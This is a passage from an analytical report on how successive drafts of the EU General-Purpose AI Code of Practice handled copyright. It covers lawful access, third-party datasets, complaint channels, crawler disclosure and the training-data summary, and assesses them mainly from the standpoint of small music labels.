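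Under the final text, a signatory can crawl the site without breaking Measure 1.2, because the crawler bypasses no barrier and the site is not a recognised infringer. If the label later wins a ruling, the commitment covers crawling from then on, but not copies the developer has already made, because the test is whether the site is recognised "at the time of web-crawling".

The label could still sue over the lack of lawful access, but it would first have to discover the copying. A small label's new release may be worth most in the months before any ruling, and the Code offers little help then.

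### Datasets compiled by someone else

Developers also use datasets that others have crawled or compiled. The first draft would have committed signatories to "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting for a dataset, and it encouraged them to ask how the supplier had dealt with opt-outs. COMMUNIA pointed out that this did not work for open datasets, because their compilers publish them for anyone to use without negotiating a contract.

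Measure 2.3 of the second draft went further. For a private dataset, signatories would make reasonable efforts to get assurances about the copyright status of the contents, lawful access and compliance with the exceptions, and then check whether those assurances were plausible. Without sufficient assurances, particularly for public datasets, they would study the dataset's description and check random samples, but would not have to check every work.

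In a January letter, the coalition warned that developers could be "wrongly exonerated from copyright liability on the back of flimsy warranties". It added that the compilers giving those warranties might be in countries where EU rules are hard to enforce. The second point is sound, because a promise from a company that nobody can sue offers little protection. But the letter left out the plausibility check and the sampling. The draft also left copyright law intact, so it did not exonerate anyone. Measure 2.3 was the most thorough dataset check in any version of the Code.

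Technology associations, by contrast, objected that the dataset check went too far. Culture Action Europe reports that they considered it a new obligation and argued that the Code should only clarify existing ones.

Measure I.2.4 of the third draft reduced the check so that signatories would only need to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had followed robots.txt. A dataset copied from the pirate music site above would pass, because the site admits all crawlers. In March the coalition warned that this would eliminate meaningful due diligence and could even guide developers towards infringement. The first claim was accurate, and the second was plausible because a developer might take compliance with robots.txt as a sign that the dataset was safe.

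The final text has no dataset measure. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Chair had told the last plenary that the drafters might drop the measure because all categories of stakeholder had criticised it. The technology associations had wanted no check. Rightsholders had wanted a stronger one, but the coalition's criticism may have contributed to the measure's removal.

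Only a sentence in Measure 1.3 remains on content scraped by third parties. It preserves the application of copyright law when signatories use that content for training. This at least avoids the false assurance of the robots.txt enquiry. But it places no commitment on signatories, and a developer that buys a dataset has fewer duties under the Code than one that runs its own crawler. The Code still covers crawling by a contractor on the developer's behalf.

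### Training outside the EU

In March the coalition also asked for the Code to make clear that the AI Act's obligations apply wherever the provider is based and wherever it trained the model. It cited Virkkunen's answer to a parliamentary question. AEPO-ARTIS, a performers' organisation that co-signed the statement, quotes her in *Commission states that GPAI models trained without respecting rights reservations* as writing that the obligation applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying takes place.

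Those words come from recital 106 of the AI Act. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, they are meant to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the EU by training under laxer rules elsewhere. The first two drafts of the Code repeated the wording in their recitals. The third draft left it out, so the coalition was in effect asking for its return. The final text does not restore it.

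The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais raised a serious legal objection to the idea in MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). He argued that copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where a model is trained governs the training. Developers who train a model abroad would not have to respect EU opt-outs under copyright law, though Quintais accepted that the AI Act in practice makes respecting copyright rules a condition of entering the EU market.

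The drafters heard about the issue after the third draft. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* records a meeting on 4 June 2025 with the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, about the draft's "territorial scope of application". It does not show what was said or whether it affected the outcome. (The list names no meeting with IMPALA, although Peukert met the music publishers' body ICMP, another member of the coalition, four days before the March statement.)

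The final commitments limit the effect of this omission for signatories. They concern models placed on the EU market and make no exception for crawling done abroad, so a signatory that crawls from the United States for such a model must still respect paywalls. The missing sentence would have been more useful where the Code has no specific measure, as with purchased datasets. The issue was still being debated in 2026, when the EPP Group, the European Parliament's largest, called in *Clear rules for AI training on creative works* for EU copyright law to apply to any generative AI on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

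### Were there "notable gains for rightsholders"?

Culture Action Europe had opposed the third draft, partly because it required developers to make only "reasonable efforts" to avoid sites that were "already illegal". In July it said the final text "brings notable gains for rightsholders", because almost all the relevant measures had changed from efforts to commitments. Its change of mind carries some weight because it had taken part in the copyright working group and shared many of the coalition's complaints. Slaughter and May also concluded that many of the changes favoured rightsholders.

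Culture Action Europe's description is accurate on piracy sites and opt-outs, where the coalition's objection to efforts clauses seems to have had some effect. But it overstates the commitment on lawful access. It summarises Measure 1.2 as a commitment to use only lawfully accessible content and not to access pirated content, while signatories commit only to respect technical barriers and avoid recognised piracy sites. The first draft's firm commitment to lawful access was broader. Culture Action Europe also doesn't mention that the dataset check was removed.

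The coalition rejected the same text later that month. The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Culture Action Europe compared the final text with earlier drafts, while the coalition judged it against what it thought the AI Act required.

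## Complaints and information for rightsholders

A label that suspects an AI developer of copying its recordings cannot inspect the training data or force the developer to answer. The Code's copyright chapter therefore asks signatories to publish some information about how they collect data and to accept complaints. Small labels need the information because every version of the Code since the second draft has required complaints to be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". They also need the complaint channel, since they may otherwise have to hire a lawyer just to get a reply.

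Training is also harder to prove than other uses, because only the developer knows what went into the training data, while anyone can read a chatbot's answers. The Hungarian publisher's case against Google lacked evidence of training, but Szpunar accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the publisher's articles to answer questions.

### What rightsholders could complain about

| Text | Subject of complaints | Duty to handle them | Small AI companies |
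|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 5.3 | Any use of a rightsholder's works in developing a model (encouraged only) | Encouraged to have "appropriate" procedures | No separate rule |
| Second draft, 2.11 | Unauthorised use of specific works in training | Internal process, as a performance indicator | Exempt, but must name a point of contact |
| Third draft, I.2.6 | Breaches of the Code's copyright section | None stated | Included |
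| Final text, 1.5 | Breaches of the Code's copyright chapter | Diligent, non-arbitrary action within a reasonable time | Included |

The first draft only encouraged signatories to name a point of contact and take complaints, but it envisaged that collecting societies and other representatives could complain on a rightsholder's behalf, which would suit a label with no legal staff. The second draft dropped the mention of representatives, and the third restored it.

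Measure 2.11 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* turned the encouragement into a commitment for larger companies. It covered only cases "where no relevant exception under Union law applies", and a label and a developer would often have disagreed about whether an exception applied.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* limited rightsholders' complaints to breaches of a signatory's commitments in the copyright section. Previously, a rightsholder could complain that a developer had used its works without permission. Slaughter and May listed this among the draft's material changes, and Rights Alliance objected that the draft restricted complaints. The final text kept the narrower scope.

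### One label's complaint under three texts

A label disallows a signatory's crawler in its robots.txt file, but its server logs show that the crawler downloaded an album from its website anyway. The label also suspects that the crawler took a second album from a pirate site that no court has ruled on.

Under the second draft, the label could have complained about both albums. It would have had to make a plausible case that the developer used them for training, which the label could not prove from server logs. It would also have had to argue that no exception applied, citing its opt-out for the first album and the lack of lawful access for the second. If the developer was a small company, the label could have written to the point of contact, but the developer had not committed to take complaints.

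Under the third draft, the complaint about the first album becomes easier to make. The signatory promised to use crawlers that obey robots.txt when it collects training data, and the logs are direct evidence that this crawler did not. The label does not have to prove that the album was used to train a model. But it can no longer complain about the second album, because crawling an unrecognised pirate site does not break any commitment.

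The result is the same under the final text, except that the signatory must now deal with the complaint about the first album diligently and within a reasonable time. The text does not prescribe an outcome, so the signatory could fix its crawler, apologise and close the complaint without paying the label or disclosing whether it trained on the album. No version of the Code let rightsholders appeal to anyone outside the company, although the final text confirms that they keep their usual legal remedies.

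The change of scope also allows one new kind of complaint. Measure 2.11 covered only complaints about training, but a label can now complain that a signatory lacks proper safeguards against infringing output, for instance if a model reproduces one of the label's recordings.

### The "empty gesture"

In the March statement IMPALA published, the coalition called the third draft's complaints mechanism "an empty gesture rather than a meaningful enforcement tool". It objected that complaints could concern only the Code and that the draft did not set out what developers should do to resolve them.

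The objection about complaint handling was sound. The third draft let signatories refuse complaints that were manifestly unfounded or excessive, which implies that they should act on the rest, but a company could have argued that a web form was enough. The final text closes this gap and drops "excessive" as a ground for refusal. A signatory may now refuse a complaint only if it is manifestly unfounded or if the signatory has already answered an identical one from the same rightsholder. This helps labels with large catalogues, which may have to complain many times about different recordings.

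The drafters did not widen the scope. Their introduction to the third draft describes the new scope without giving a reason. One reasonable argument for it is that a company can check whether its crawler obeyed robots.txt, whereas nobody can yet say with confidence when the text and data mining exception applies. Companies might therefore have refused most complaints about unauthorised use if the channel had covered them.

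However, the drafters were removing commitments at the same time, and each removal eliminated a ground for complaint. The second draft's commitments on lawful access and third-party datasets would have supported many complaints even under a rule limited to breaches of the Code, but both were gone by July. "Empty gesture" is therefore close to accurate for a label whose recordings reached a developer in a purchased dataset, though too harsh if the developer ignored the label's robots.txt.

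### Lighter duties for small AI companies

In the January letter on IMPALA's website, the coalition objected to "privileges" for small and medium-sized AI companies. It accepted that a company's size could affect how it fulfils its duties, but said small companies still have those duties because they "do not enjoy derogations from copyright law".

IMPALA shows little sympathy for small developers, although its own members are overwhelmingly small firms. Its position is consistent because a company with 20 employees can copy as many recordings as one with 20,000, and the label loses the same licence fee. The argument for some relief is that answering complaints takes staff time, which small developers lack as much as small labels do.

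The letter overstated the exemptions for small companies. It implied that the second draft excused them from having a copyright policy, but Measure 2.1 required one from every signatory. Small companies were fully exempt from only one commitment in the copyright section, the complaint mechanism. They were also exempt from seven of the section's 16 performance indicators, most of which concerned record-keeping.

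The first draft exempted small companies from measures against infringing output and from talks on opt-out standards. The third draft removed all outright exemptions from the copyright section, and the final text did not restore them. The coalition therefore got what it wanted on complaints, although it is unclear whether its letter was the reason. The final text's general allowance for company size does not apply to the complaint mechanism, but "a reasonable time" may still be longer for a company with no legal department.

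The coalition also criticised lighter treatment for companies that modify an existing model. The chairs wrote in the second draft that such a company's duties should cover only its modification. A company that further trained an open model on a label's catalogue would be responsible for using the catalogue, but not for the original training data. The coalition saw this as a loophole for "AI models built on illegal content". That is a real risk if the original developer is hard to reach, though a developer that places its model on the EU market has its own duties.

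### Crawler names and copyright policies

Since robots.txt blocks crawlers by name, the first draft committed signatories to publishing the names of all crawlers they used to develop their models and explaining how they respected opt-outs. Measure 2.8 of the second draft kept this commitment and suggested a web feed to alert rightsholders to changes.

The third draft weakened the commitment. Signatories would take "reasonable measures to enable affected rightsholders to obtain information" about crawlers and compliance with opt-outs, and publishing it became only an example of how to do so. In March the coalition claimed that the draft "removes entirely" the requirements for transparency about opt-outs, and that developers did not have to disclose whether or how they complied. This was wrong, because Measure I.2.3(4) still required signatories to make information available. But they could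 have done so by answering individual requests, in which case a small label would have had to work out which developers to ask and write to each one.

COMMUNIA gave a more accurate account, describing a move from public disclosure to "bilateral obligations" between developers and rightsholders. But Measure 1.3(4) contradicts its further claim that the final text kept this approach and left out all commitments to public disclosure. Signatories commit to publish information about their crawlers and opt-out measures, and to offer rightsholders automatic notification of updates. This is stronger than the second draft, in which a web feed for updates was only a suggestion. A label that learns of a new crawler can block it from then on, though it may be too late for recordings the crawler has already copied.

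COMMUNIA was right about the summary of the copyright policy. The second draft committed signatories to publish one, while the third draft and the final text only encourage it. A label could learn from a summary, for example, how a company screens purchased datasets, which the crawler information does not cover. Even under the second draft, a company could have withheld confidential business information.

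Under the first draft, signatories would also have kept records of their data sources and their authorisations to use protected content, and given these to the AI Office on request. Labels would not have seen the records, but the AI Office could have used them to check a label's suspicions. The later copyright sections contain no equivalent measure.

### The public summary of training content

Rightsholders cannot tell from a crawler's name which recordings it took, so the coalition looked to the AI Act's mandatory summary of training content for this information. The AI Office excluded the summary from the first survey on the Code, as the form published by COMMUNIA (2024) shows, but participants could comment on its template separately.

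The coalition wanted a summary detailed enough for rightsholders to find out whether a developer had used their content. In January it argued that the AI Office's draft template would not achieve this. In March it added that meaningful transparency would take "little technical or financial effort" and that developers should not use trade secret law to hide infringements.

It gave no evidence about the cost, which depends on what developers would have to list. A company that records the web addresses it crawls could publish them fairly cheaply. Identifying the owner of every recording at those addresses would be far harder, because copyright does not require registration and no complete register exists.

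The Commission published the final template for the training-data summary on 24 July 2025. Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* describes its three parts: general information about the provider, the model and the training data; a list of data sources; and an account of how the provider processed the data, including how it respected opt-outs. The summary covers all stages of training but not material that a finished model looks up while answering a question. Providers must give more detail about public datasets than about licensed or private ones, partly to protect trade secrets.

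For scraped content, providers must name their crawlers, state when they collected the data, and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. According to the European Commission, small and medium-sized providers have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large provider that scraped a million domains would list 100,000, while a small one would list 1,000. The coalition's objection to special rules for small companies applies more strongly to this difference than to the final Code.

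A small label is unlikely to learn from the template whether a developer used its recordings. The label's own website will probably fall outside the top 10% unless it hosts a lot of audio. A large video platform may well be on the list, but the label still won't know which of the platform's millions of videos the developer copied. The summary can help the label narrow its search, but it is much less detailed than the records IMPALA asked for in 2023.

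The Commission recommends that providers go further and tell rightsholders, on request, about the use of their works from specific domains. This would be much more useful to a label, but it is voluntary. A label can also ask a court to order disclosure under the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, but it generally has to bring an infringement case first.

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution, calls for an itemised list of every protected work used in training. If a provider were not fully transparent, courts could in some circumstances presume that it had used a work, and the provider would have to prove otherwise. The label would then no longer have to prove something that only the developer can see, which is its main difficulty. The proposal would probably need new legislation, since the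 AI Act requires only a summary. The Commission replied in July 2026 that it would explore whether rightsholders needed further ways to obtain information, but it did not endorse the presumption.

### What is known about practice

According to Clifford Chance, the AI Office said that until August 2026 it would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they did not implement everything immediately after signing. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider that fails to publish a proper training summary up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

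Signatories have discussed the copyright measures with the AI Office in a taskforce. A meeting on 13 March 2026 covered Measures 1.4 and 1.5, on infringing outputs and complaints. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that on 17 July the AI Office went through the duty to inform rightsholders about crawlers. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* confirms that signatories are expected both to publish this information and to offer automatic notifications. Neither account states how many signatories already do so.

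Signatories must also publicise their complaint channels, so a label can check whether a company has one. Judging whether the channels work is harder, because no figures on the number of complaints or their outcomes appear to be public. Companies that have not signed the copyright chapter, such as xAI, have made no commitment under the Code to accept complaints.
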